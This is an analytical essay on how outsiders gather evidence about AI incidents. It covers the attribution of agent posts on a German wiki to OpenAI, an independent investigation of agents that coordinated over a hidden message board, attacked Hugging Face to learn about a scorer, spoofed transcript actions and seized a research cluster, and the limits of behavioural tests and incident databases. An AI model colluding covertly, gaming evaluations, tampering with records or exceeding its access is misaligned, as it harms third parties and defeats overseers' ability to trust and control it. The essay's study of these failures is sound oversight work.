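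An example with invented but plausible numbers shows how much the visits add. Suppose an outsider, before looking at any of this, thinks there is a one in four chance (odds of 1 to 3) that OpenAI ran the agents.

| Evidence | Probability if OpenAI ran the agents | Probability if another organisation did | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the names refer to OpenAI | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| Nearly all edits come from Azure | 50% | 20% | 2.5 |
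| OpenAI staff visit and the editing stops a day later | 20% | 2% | 10 |

The names and addresses together multiply the odds by 7.5, raising the probability to 71 percent, which is enough to justify further investigation but not a headline. Adding the visits raises it to 96 percent. The 2 percent in the last row would be lower if the names had not referred to OpenAI, since such names would attract the company's employees even if somebody else had invented them.

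### What OpenAI confirmed and denied

Seetharaman and Satter broke the story for Reuters in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, on the day the researchers published their report. OpenAI told them it couldn't respond to a report it hadn't seen, because Reuters and the researchers had declined to share it in advance. The four researchers had used only public records to infer which company the agents came from. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) notes that this was an educated guess and that OpenAI later confirmed it.

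The confirmation did not settle the argument about disclosure. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks and kept it quiet while the company dealt with its agents' July breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The visits on 21 June suggest that some employees knew even earlier, about eleven weeks before the story.

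OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not told the public. It said it had treated misalignment, meaning behavior that departs from what people intended, mostly as a research question to cover in technical publications. It considered the Hugging Face breach different because it had harmed the security of both companies. OpenAI also said that no industry standard existed for reporting such behavior and promised to publish a framework.

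Representative Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company refused to answer (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). The industry's lack of an agreed standard is a poor reason for not answering a direct question. The European Commission had received a report about the wiki by 7 September but wouldn't say when it arrived, so it is unclear whether OpenAI told European officials before or after the story was published. Outside reviewers spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach, but they had no mandate to examine the wiki incident because, according to Redwood Research, their investigation excluded earlier incidents.

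Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that some investigators at OpenAI wanted to look at a broader pattern of agent activity and that others, including legal advisers, resisted. OpenAI said it was false that its legal team had "discouraged investigation of the incident". Both accounts could be accurate if the lawyers accepted an inquiry into one episode and objected to a wider one. Outsiders would need internal emails to decide between the accounts, and those are not on any wiki. Nolan's article attributes to Reuters comments from employees who said that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. The Reuters story reports secrecy and resistance to a wider investigation, but no such pressure.

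### What the posts could not show

The researchers had the agents' messages but not the reasoning behind them, which only OpenAI could read. Language models write out intermediate steps before they act, and those steps might have shown whether an agent understood that it was breaking a rule. The researchers also lacked the agents' instructions, so they inferred from the posts that the developers had meant the agents to read the web without writing to it. This is very likely right, but other readers inferred a different purpose for the exercise. Ars Technica described the likely setting as a test of hacking ability, while collusion.wiki describes a web-retrieval task.

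The posts have no denominator either. Suppose 3,700 agents posted. If OpenAI ran 4,000 of them on these questions, nearly all joined in, while if it ran 4 million, fewer than one in a thousand did. The first would point to a habit that the whole model had learned. In the second case, a few agents might have stumbled on an opportunity. A website can't record an agent that never visited it, so no amount of searching outside OpenAI will supply the missing number. (Even 3,700 is a rough guide to the number of agents, because one agent can use several names.)

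Secondary accounts also disagree about simpler matters, such as when the posting happened and how long it lasted. SiliconANGLE's dates imply about a month, Ars Technica gives six weeks, and Nolan gives two months. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), an AI-generated database entry, places the episode in 2024. The edit history is the better source for these dates because the wiki's software dated each edit as it happened.

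### Searching for other sites

Within hours of the report, other people were using its data to look for more posts. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the same odd names and phrases. By 9 September six sets of investigators had shared their findings publicly or with Reuters. Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, describe three kinds of match, which differ a good deal in strength:

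- Identical strings of data on the German wiki and another site, from around the same time. This is the strongest. Two sites will almost never share a random string of twelve letters and digits by accident, because there are about 5 × 10¹⁸ of them.
- Similar or identical usernames. An unusual name is worth something, but a name like "researcher" is worth very little.
- Work on the same obscure question, such as cancer rates in Iowa. Students and other companies' agents may also want to know about cancer in Iowa.

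Each of these matches connects one set of posts to another, so the link to OpenAI has to come from the German wiki. If an outsider is 90 percent sure that the same group of agents wrote on both sites and 96 percent sure that OpenAI ran the group, the probability that OpenAI's agents wrote on the new site is about 86 percent. After OpenAI's confirmation, the second figure is close to 100 percent, so most of the remaining doubt is about the match. The investigators also traced some posts to Azure, but this adds little, for the reasons given earlier.

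Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI found 18 new sites, Von Arx's group found 23, and Swarmchasers, a group of volunteers on Discord, had linked 14 to likely agent activity. Most of the volunteers' finds consisted of a handful of posts, and they hadn't traced most of the sites to any company. Reuters couldn't verify each claim, but everyone it spoke to put the total above ten.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the investigators mostly started with the same posts from the same wiki. If a second group of agents had used different names and worked on different questions, all six searches would probably have missed it. Researchers estimate uncounted deaths from the overlap between lists of the dead, but using that method here would probably underestimate the number of undiscovered sites for the same reason.

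Automated searches can also produce false matches faster than people can check them. If an agent looks at 100,000 pages and wrongly flags one in 10,000, it will report ten pages unrelated to the case. Somebody has to open each one and read the posts in context.

Publishing the posts also made later finds easier to fake. While only the agents and the researchers knew a string, finding it elsewhere was excellent evidence. Once the posts could be downloaded, a prankster could paste the same string into any open wiki within seconds and use a language model to write convincing new messages around it. A post that first appeared after 4 September is therefore almost worthless as evidence unless something else supports it. For older posts, investigators need a date that the person posting couldn't choose, such as the one in a wiki's edit history or, better, the one on a copy that a web archive saved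 before the report came out. Researchers can also keep a few distinctive strings out of their report, so that a later find containing one of them is much harder to forge.

Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that agents made close to 30 edits to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki between May and July. If the same group of agents made those edits, OpenAI didn't shut down all the activity on 22 June, when the posts on DseWiki stopped, though it may have ended one set of runs or blocked one site. The visits from San Francisco still point to OpenAI, but they are now weaker evidence that anyone there brought the activity under control.

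### When the website's owner investigates

Volunteers can read what an agent posted, but a website's owner can also see requests that left no visible post and the address each came from. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, searched its own services and published the results on 5 October. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that the foundation found edits made without the approval its rules require for bots, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool, and millions of automated requests. It found no sign that the agents had used its sites to coordinate or had stolen data. That negative finding is more informative than a volunteer's would be because Wikimedia could search its own logs.

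Wikimedia also published a list of the edits so others could check its work. OpenAI did not respond to Greig's request for comment. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) points out that the foundation wrote that it "believes" OpenAI ran the agents, a qualification missing from both articles' headlines.

Few of the other sites could have done the same. Wikimedia has a security team and still complained about how much effort the search took. Helmut Leitner, the retired developer who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, told Reuters that OpenAI had not contacted him.

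Wikimedia was also careful about attributing harm, writing only that the agents' traffic "may have contributed" to the partial failure of one of its services in May. The logs can show that the requests arrived before the service failed. To find out whether they caused the failure, Wikimedia's engineers would have to work out how close the service already was to its limit and whether it would have stayed up without those requests.

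## Investigations and tests on the operator's terms

Neither Wikimedia's logs nor the posts on other sites contained the agents' instructions or reasoning. An outsider who wants to see such records usually has to accept the operator's conditions. OpenAI let outsiders investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days on the company's premises. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, presents their findings and describes the conditions in unusual detail. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

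OpenAI had been measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a string of text called a flag. The company meant each agent to work alone, but the agents all installed software from the same internal store, and some found they could leave one another messages there. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

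Many of these agents had impossible tasks. They had worked out how to compute the flags without breaking into anything, but they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for doing so. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so a computed flag would have been enough to pass.

### What OpenAI allowed

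On 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them only for testing?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did ExploitGym itself contribute to the misbehavior?

The first six resemble questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. Other questions from METR's proposal were out of scope, including how the behavior arose in training and whether it was part of a broader pattern. The quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation was also out of scope.

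The investigators could request data from OpenAI but couldn't search its systems. They spoke with nine of its researchers. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model, an unreleased one that accounted for about 95 percent of the attacking agents, so they couldn't query it. That ruled out the most direct test of cause, which would have been to rerun the model on solvable tasks and see whether it still looked for ways to cheat. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free API credits to have OpenAI's models help read the records.

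OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. It said that a model first gained administrator control of the software store on 26 June and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. The investigators had no mandate to check the claim about 26 June. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message between agents to 12 May and reports that an internal team noticed such activity later that month. The managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know about the message board. Between 13 and 19 July, agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

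These events are the best public evidence of what the company knew and when. Most of them fall outside the dates, and none of the seven questions concerned what OpenAI's staff knew. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing them voluntarily. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) took its headline finding from the company's own technical report. Such an admission is believable, but no outsider has checked whether it is complete.

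### From 285 transcripts to 1,300

On their first visit the investigators received about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more. OpenAI had picked these 285 or so by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. This is a reasonable way to find out how an attack worked and a bad way to find out how many agents took part. An agent that read the message board and left Hugging Face alone might match none of the keywords, so the share of agents that joined the attack would look close to 100 percent. In the fuller data it was about 700 out of 1,200, or 58 percent. (OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in all, so the share of those that attacked was a few percent at most.)

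In early August the investigators asked for broader data. OpenAI preferred to continue with the existing set, saying that the rest would take substantial time to assemble. On their second visit, the investigators measured how much they were missing. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 attack messages and traced a quarter of them. After allowing for agents that its search had missed, it estimated the true share at roughly 30 percent.

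OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. It had selected these with one simple search for any ExploitGym transcript from the two models that contained the message board's address. A published report would otherwise have had to say that the investigators had seen less than a third of the relevant activity, and a specific number is harder for a company to ignore than a general complaint about missing data. That may have prompted OpenAI to share more, or it may just have needed the extra time.

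With about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues traced another 100 random messages. They found the exact action that wrote 93 of them. For six more they found the agent but not the action, and they couldn't trace the last one. If the transcripts had covered the agents behind only 90 percent of messages, the chance of matching at least 99 of the 100 to an agent would have been about three in 10,000. Most transcripts also had small gaps where actions were missing, so they conclude that they had a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

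### Why coverage matters more than size

Many of the 285 transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), but choosing ten times as many with the same keywords would still have left out the same kinds of agent. Tracing 100 short messages revealed this gap, which reading the chosen transcripts could not have done.

A negative finding is also stronger when investigators have seen more of the activity. The investigators searched all of the transcripts for agents that tried to warn a human about the hacking. Between three and six agents considered it, but none did. This fuller set of transcripts left less than 10 percent of the activity unseen. If the investigators had searched only the first set, 70 percent would have been unseen, and that part could have contained warnings.

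The check counts messages rather than agents, so it can miss a gap in the transcripts when the missing agents posted little. Suppose 1,000 agents posted 60 messages each and 200 others posted one each. If the transcripts left out all 200 quiet agents, they would still cover 99.7 percent of the messages. The simple search should have picked up quiet agents that visited the board, but the tracing can't confirm that it did.

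Both sets of records also came from OpenAI. Still, the company would have had trouble hiding an agent. Deleting only its transcript would leave messages on the board without an author, and deleting those too would leave other agents' replies to them. Changing a few lines inside a transcript would have been easier. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign that they had been altered. The investigators had a source that OpenAI didn't control for one point. Hugging Face had reported cutting the attackers off on 13 July, and the transcripts show the agents losing access then.

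### What remained uncertain

The agents had tampered with the evidence. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contain a "spoofed" action, where the transcript shows one command and the computer ran another. In one test, an agent appears to run a command that should print REAL, but the recorded output is SPOOFTEST. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments meant to fool the scorer rather than people. The investigators concede that they might not be able to see very skilled tampering, but argue that they would then expect to find some attempts of middling quality too, and they found none. That argument is persuasive, though it assumes that the agents improved gradually.

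A larger problem is that the investigators couldn't read most of the material, so they gave it to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The model made errors that they didn't catch for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Its first search for deception missed the spoofed actions. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. For example, one agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under the label "isolated diagnostics", and the model's summary never made clear that this was deceptive.

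GPT-5.6 Sol had also run about 5 percent of the attacking agents. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies from it, but they write that they cannot rule out that it lied to them, and that reading about collusion might even have made it more inclined to collude. An unrelated model with public weights could have checked for this by rereading a random sample of the transcripts on OpenAI's own machines, which would have kept confidential material inside the company.

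These doubts affect some of the report's claims more than others. The investigators could check a quoted message or a message count fairly directly. A claim that agents "rarely" reasoned about hiding from humans deserves less confidence, because it depends on a model detecting such reasoning in millions of words.

The investigators also acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting anyone in. In a footnote they say that these incentives affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stand by their substantive conclusions. The tone is probably somewhat kinder than it would otherwise have been. This pressure is most likely to have influenced the praise for OpenAI's openness and least likely to have influenced findings such as the number of traced messages.

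### How a redaction statement works

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of its scope and terms. METR puts a redaction summary statement at the top so that readers don't mistake a redacted report for a complete one. In this one, METR states that, except where noted, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

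The exceptions appear in the text. The investigators had quoted more than 100 pieces of the agents' reasoning in their private report, but OpenAI let them publish only thirty verbatim, so the investigators paraphrased others in curly brackets. A note marks where OpenAI removed context about how the main model was trained and used. Readers can see roughly where information is missing and what it concerned.

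The statement is valuable because the company can't edit it into something false without METR's cooperation. But, as with the earlier report on four companies, readers have to trust the reviewers' judgement of what was important. In that report, METR called this judgement subjective and disclosed that some interesting details supporting its main claims had been left out without a note. It also said that its relationships with the companies had shaped the process, which let them drop out silently.

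A statement that nothing was redacted also doesn't prove that reviewers had good access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reported no redactions, although Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. There was little to redact because the reviewers had worked only from the company's internal report and had seen little beyond Anthropic's own argument.

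### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had much deeper access for its next review, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR again took no payment but accepted free use of the company's models.

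They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

The redaction statement in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is very different from OpenAI's. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

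| | Hugging Face investigation | October review of Anthropic's report | November assessment of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewers saw | The message board and about 1,300 transcripts | Anthropic's internal risk report | Internal data and staff, over eleven weeks |
| What the company could do | Redact non-public information | Redact anything or veto publication | Redact non-public information |
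| What it removed | Some verbatim reasoning and details of training | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Readers can infer little from the cuts about whether Anthropic had something to hide, because a company with an unusually fast research program and nothing embarrassing in its files would also keep its methods from competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives commercial sensitivity and possible misuse as the reasons for showing some information to evaluators but not to the public. Those reasons are sound, but they also mean that the public is likely to see less of an evaluator's evidence when the evaluator has better access.

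In the published part of its evidence, METR found that scores on an index combining many benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other defensible analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. This supports some acceleration but doesn't by itself establish a doubling. Readers who are more confident than that in "about twice as fast" are relying on METR's reading of evidence they can't see, and METR says much of that evidence has several plausible interpretations.

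Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders will generally have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but shouldn't have to trust its judgement on hard scientific questions. She thinks the Hugging Face report came close to this standard. It described its methods but left out the investigators' prompts and code. The Anthropic assessment falls well short, because a second expert can't look at the redacted data and disagree.

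METR's access produced one finding that the public could not have reached alone. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and included the words "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold.

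Anthropic allowed this to appear, which is some evidence that it doesn't use redactions to suppress criticism. In an earlier review, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and too coarse to show much about risk. The November finding is less clearly against Anthropic's interest, though. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and faster progress at his own company supports his argument.

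### Testing the public product

Outsiders can test a public chatbot without anyone's permission. They choose the questions, nobody can redact the answers, and another group can repeat the work.

Testing is especially useful when it starts from a real transcript. Suppose a family has a chat in which a bot encouraged a man's delusion. A researcher can give the bot the same conversation up to the last message and collect 100 replies. If 30 of them encourage the delusion, the company will struggle to dismiss the original as a fluke or a forgery. If none do, the researcher has learned less, because the company may have changed the model since the chat.

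The tested system can differ from the deployed one in more than its version. A newspaper that tests a public chatbot learns little about an insurer's claims assistant built on the same model. The insurer adds its own instructions, connects the assistant to patients' files and gives it to employees who may accept whatever it suggests. Testers also tend to ask short, clear questions, unlike a distressed user who may write for six hours.

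The Hugging Face attack shows how much a public product can differ from what a company runs internally. The public could not test the main model. Anyone could use GPT-5.6 Sol, but only with cybersecurity filters that OpenAI had switched off for ExploitGym. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states in a heading that the company's production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. The investigators had no mandate to test this claim, but they thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. If so, tests of the public product would have produced reassuring and fairly accurate results about that product, but given no sign of what was happening inside the company.

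Models can also recognise tests. The ExploitGym agents read the paper describing the benchmark and spent days planning around a scoring rule in it. OpenAI calls this kind of reasoning about an evaluation "metagaming". In this case it made the agents behave worse, but a model that can tell a test from ordinary use could also behave better during the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this with software that detected laboratory emissions tests. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference in 2014 by measuring the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads. AI testers can similarly use real users' conversations instead of invented ones, but the best source of real conversations is the company's own logs.

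### Failures that tests never reach

A model can pass every test and still be unsafe, even if it does not detect that it is being tested. In *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Liu works out the limits for a tester who sees only what a system does.

Suppose a chatbot behaves perfectly except in certain situations, and each test has a probability ε of reaching one of them. The probability that n independent tests all miss is

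(1 − ε)ⁿ ≈ e^(−εn).

If each test has probability ε of reaching the failure, a tester needs about 3/ε tests for a 95 percent chance of reaching it at least once. If ε is 1 in 10,000, that is about 30,000 tests, and 10,000 would miss the failure more than a third of the time. Liu proves that, however the tester analyzes the transcripts, the number of tests needed for any fixed chance of detection grows at least in proportion to 1/ε, because a safe system and an unsafe one can produce identical transcripts until a test reaches the failure.

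If ε is zero, the number of tests makes no difference. Suppose the chatbot starts to encourage delusions only after 200 messages, and every test conversation stops at 50. A million clean tests are then as probable for this chatbot as for a safe one, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The message board is a real example. An agent tested alone, with nobody else's messages to find, could never have joined a swarm, however many times OpenAI repeated the run.

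ε is the chance that a test meets the failure, which can be very different from the chance that a user does. If the failure appears only after 200 messages and no test runs that long, ε is zero. But if one in 1,000 user conversations passes 200 messages, a service with 100 million conversations a day has 100,000 that could fail this way.

To turn good test results into a claim about real use, a tester needs what Liu calls a bridge assumption, which is a reason to think that the tests cover the situations that matter. For this chatbot there are several ways to get one:

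- The tester can run conversations of 500 messages, which extends the tests to the missing situations.
- The operator can end every conversation at 50 messages, so that real use never leaves the range that the tester covered.
- Someone trustworthy can examine evidence other than behavior, such as the model's internals.

The second and third need the operator's help. The first doesn't, but the tester has to guess that length is what matters, and the trigger might instead be a language, a date or a tool that the tests never used.

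Liu's unsafe system is arguably a worst case, built to copy a safe one everywhere the tester looks. Real models usually change more gradually, and a chatbot that behaves badly at message 200 may already be too agreeable at message 40. That is a good reason to keep testing, and Liu accepts that behavioral tests remain useful for finding faults and for estimating risk in the situations they cover. But testers who rely on gradual change are making an assumption about behavior they haven't tested. They can check it by running some conversations much longer than the rest and seeing whether they could have predicted the outcomes from the short ones.

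## Incident databases and compulsory reports

Some failures that no tester finds happen in public and reach the news. Two databases collect these stories. The AI Incident Database (AIID), which belongs to the US nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, relies on human editors. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor that relies on language models. The databases' totals can't show that AI is becoming more dangerous, though people often cite them as evidence that it is.

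The two databases differ greatly in size. Incident numbers on the AI Incident Database's front page had reached 1,828 by mid-November 2026, though the true count is a little lower if editors have retired duplicates. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 entries in early December, up from roughly 14,652 in early May, an increase of about 23 a day.

### From news story to entry

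On 4 September 2026, Reuters published its story about OpenAI's agents on the German wiki. The story then reached each database by a different route.

Anyone can submit a news story to the AIID. Each source document is called a "report", and an editor decides which incident it belongs to. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The editor asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. If the event is already in the database, the editor adds the story to the existing record, which also takes in later lawsuits and company responses. The editor dates the incident to the day of the event where possible and uses an article's publication date only as a last resort.

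The word "alleged" matters because the AIID does not try to establish whether each allegation is true. Its *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the strike on the school in Minab and describes an AI targeting system as "reportedly implicated". That is an accurate record of what people have alleged, but a researcher who adds the Minab dead to a total of people killed by AI is assuming that the system took part and that it changed the result.

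The OECD's definition is stricter on paper. An incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. The harm can be an injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a "hazard", and the total of 19,565 includes both. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how a story becomes an entry:

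1. A commercial service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day, groups those about the same event and tags the groups that concern AI.
2. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, discards groups that look irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the most common label wins.
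3. Another model, o3-mini, reads three articles from different outlets and writes the title, the summary, the country and the type of harm.
4. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

A hazard is defined as an event in which an AI system could plausibly cause harm. The description mentions no person who checks individual entries, and as a result some entries labelled hazards only report that somebody gave a warning, which doesn't meet the definition. Of 17 consecutive entries dated 1 and 2 December 2026, nine were labelled hazards, and seven of those recorded warnings. One of the seven was about interviews in which Elon Musk said that AI could lead to human extinction.

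### The German wiki in both databases

The AI Incident Database has one record of the wiki case, *Incident 1668* (2026). The record lists its editor, includes three reports and dates the incident to 24 May 2026, the day the posting began. However, a timeline on the programmer Simon Willison's blog shows that agents had made test edits on another wiki on 11 May.

The OECD monitor has at least three entries on the German wiki case. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* dates the start of the episode to May 2023. A second entry from the same day places it in spring 2024. *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki*, added two days later, gives no year and combines the wiki case with the attack on Hugging Face.

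Both years are wrong. Most likely, the news stories said "this spring" or "in May" and the model, which OpenAI had trained well before 2026, added a year. Anyone who charted incidents by the dates in these summaries would put the same episode in two different years.

The duplicates probably have more than one cause. The OECD warns that articles appearing more than four days after an event are likely to be recorded as a separate event. That can't explain two entries on the same day, so the last step, in which o3-mini looks for matching entries, must have failed. The wrong years may have contributed, since a summary about 2023 and one about 2024 appear to describe different events.

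The monitor also has at least five entries for the Hugging Face attack. They run from OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) on 21 July to OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026) on 6 August. The last one appeared after OpenAI revealed the agents' internal message board, a new detail about the same attack. In all, the two events produced at least eight entries.

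Human editors make mistakes too, though fewer of this kind. Incident 1668 lists the German wiki both among the parties harmed and among the "implicated AI systems". The AIID's guide allows editors to enter platforms in that field, but a ranking of AI systems by number of incidents would then include an ordinary website.

Incident databases can date an incident months after the harm began. Hackers persuaded Meta's AI support assistant to hand over Instagram accounts, which the AIID dates to 31 May 2026. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) found that the harm began on 17 April. The paper merges the AIID, the OECD monitor and a third database, AIAAIC, into 9,001 incidents. Where both dates could be established, the database date was a median of 117 days after the harm began, and at least 485 days after in a quarter of cases. A jump in incidents in one month may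 therefore reflect harm from the previous year.

Anyone counting entries in an incident database has to open them, merge those about the same event, and take the dates from the original sources. This can change the result substantially. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the OECD monitor for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

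### Why a rising count is not a rising rate

Even a count without duplicates mixes several things together:

entries = uses × harms per use × share of harms that reach the press × entries per reported harm.

Suppose that in one year people use a chatbot three times as much, each use becomes half as likely to cause harm, and reporters cover twice as large a share of the harm. The number of entries in an incident database triples (3 × ½ × 2), even though each use has become safer.

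Mengesha and colleagues tried to measure harm separately from use when people talk to chatbots about suicide. They estimated that Americans sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million chatbot conversations in 2024 and about 12 million in 2025. The number of these conversations in which the chatbot responded badly rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, but the share fell from 60 to 33 percent.

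The trend is more believable than the totals. Almost all the estimate's inputs come from OpenAI, including the share of users who show signs of suicidal planning and the share of bad replies. Mengesha and colleagues applied both to every company's chatbots. OpenAI measured bad replies on conversations it described as challenging, so the share in ordinary use is probably much lower. If that error stayed about the same in both years, the fall is still real. Mengesha and colleagues' model gives only a 59 percent probability that use rose while harm per use fell, and a 32 percent probability that the data cannot support any classification.

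No one could have seen this decline in the AIID. Its matching entries rose from 2 to 12, and the estimated number of harmful conversations they represented rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of the increase in conversations came from two entries, one about OpenAI's own statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts and the other about an assessment of harmful chatbot characters on several platforms.

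The share of harm that enters a database also changes with the interests of the people who fill it. According to Atherton, an editor of the AIID, the database added 108 incident numbers from November 2025 to January 2026 and 148 from May to July. At least 15 of the 148 concern politics or public figures in Kosovo, a country of about 1.6 million people. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election and then searched back through the local press. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Without the Kosovo incidents, the later total would have been at most 133. One person's interests can affect the totals this much because few people contribute. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that seven submitters had supplied more than 70 percent of the AIID's incidents, and Atherton alone 23 percent.

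Press attention can raise or lower the count. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, points out that more public interest in AI brings in more reports, while incidents that have become routine get less coverage. It suggests that the second effect is probably much larger now. According to the OECD monitor's front page, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but this doesn't show that AI is getting safer, because the share would also fall if newspapers wrote more about AI companies' stock prices.

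Finally, the method can change. The OECD replaced its older software with language models in November 2024 and is still reclassifying earlier entries. Any difference between the data from before and after that date could come from the new method or from a change in the world.

### What the databases miss

Researchers who rely on one database can miss most of what the others hold. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. The monitor scans far more articles, so the AIID's small share isn't evidence of poor editing.

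Two people then coded the incidents independently, and the researchers compared their answers on a sample of 150. Agreement was 0.73 out of 1 on the type of harm and 0.67 on what had failed. Both scores fall below 0.80, the usual threshold for firm conclusions, so Jiao and colleagues treat their findings about causes as provisional. News stories also provide better evidence of what happened to a child than of why it happened.

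Neither comparison shows how many incidents all the databases miss. Researchers use the overlap between lists of the dead to estimate how many deaths went unrecorded, but they can't do the same here because all three databases draw mainly on the press and tend to miss the same incidents.

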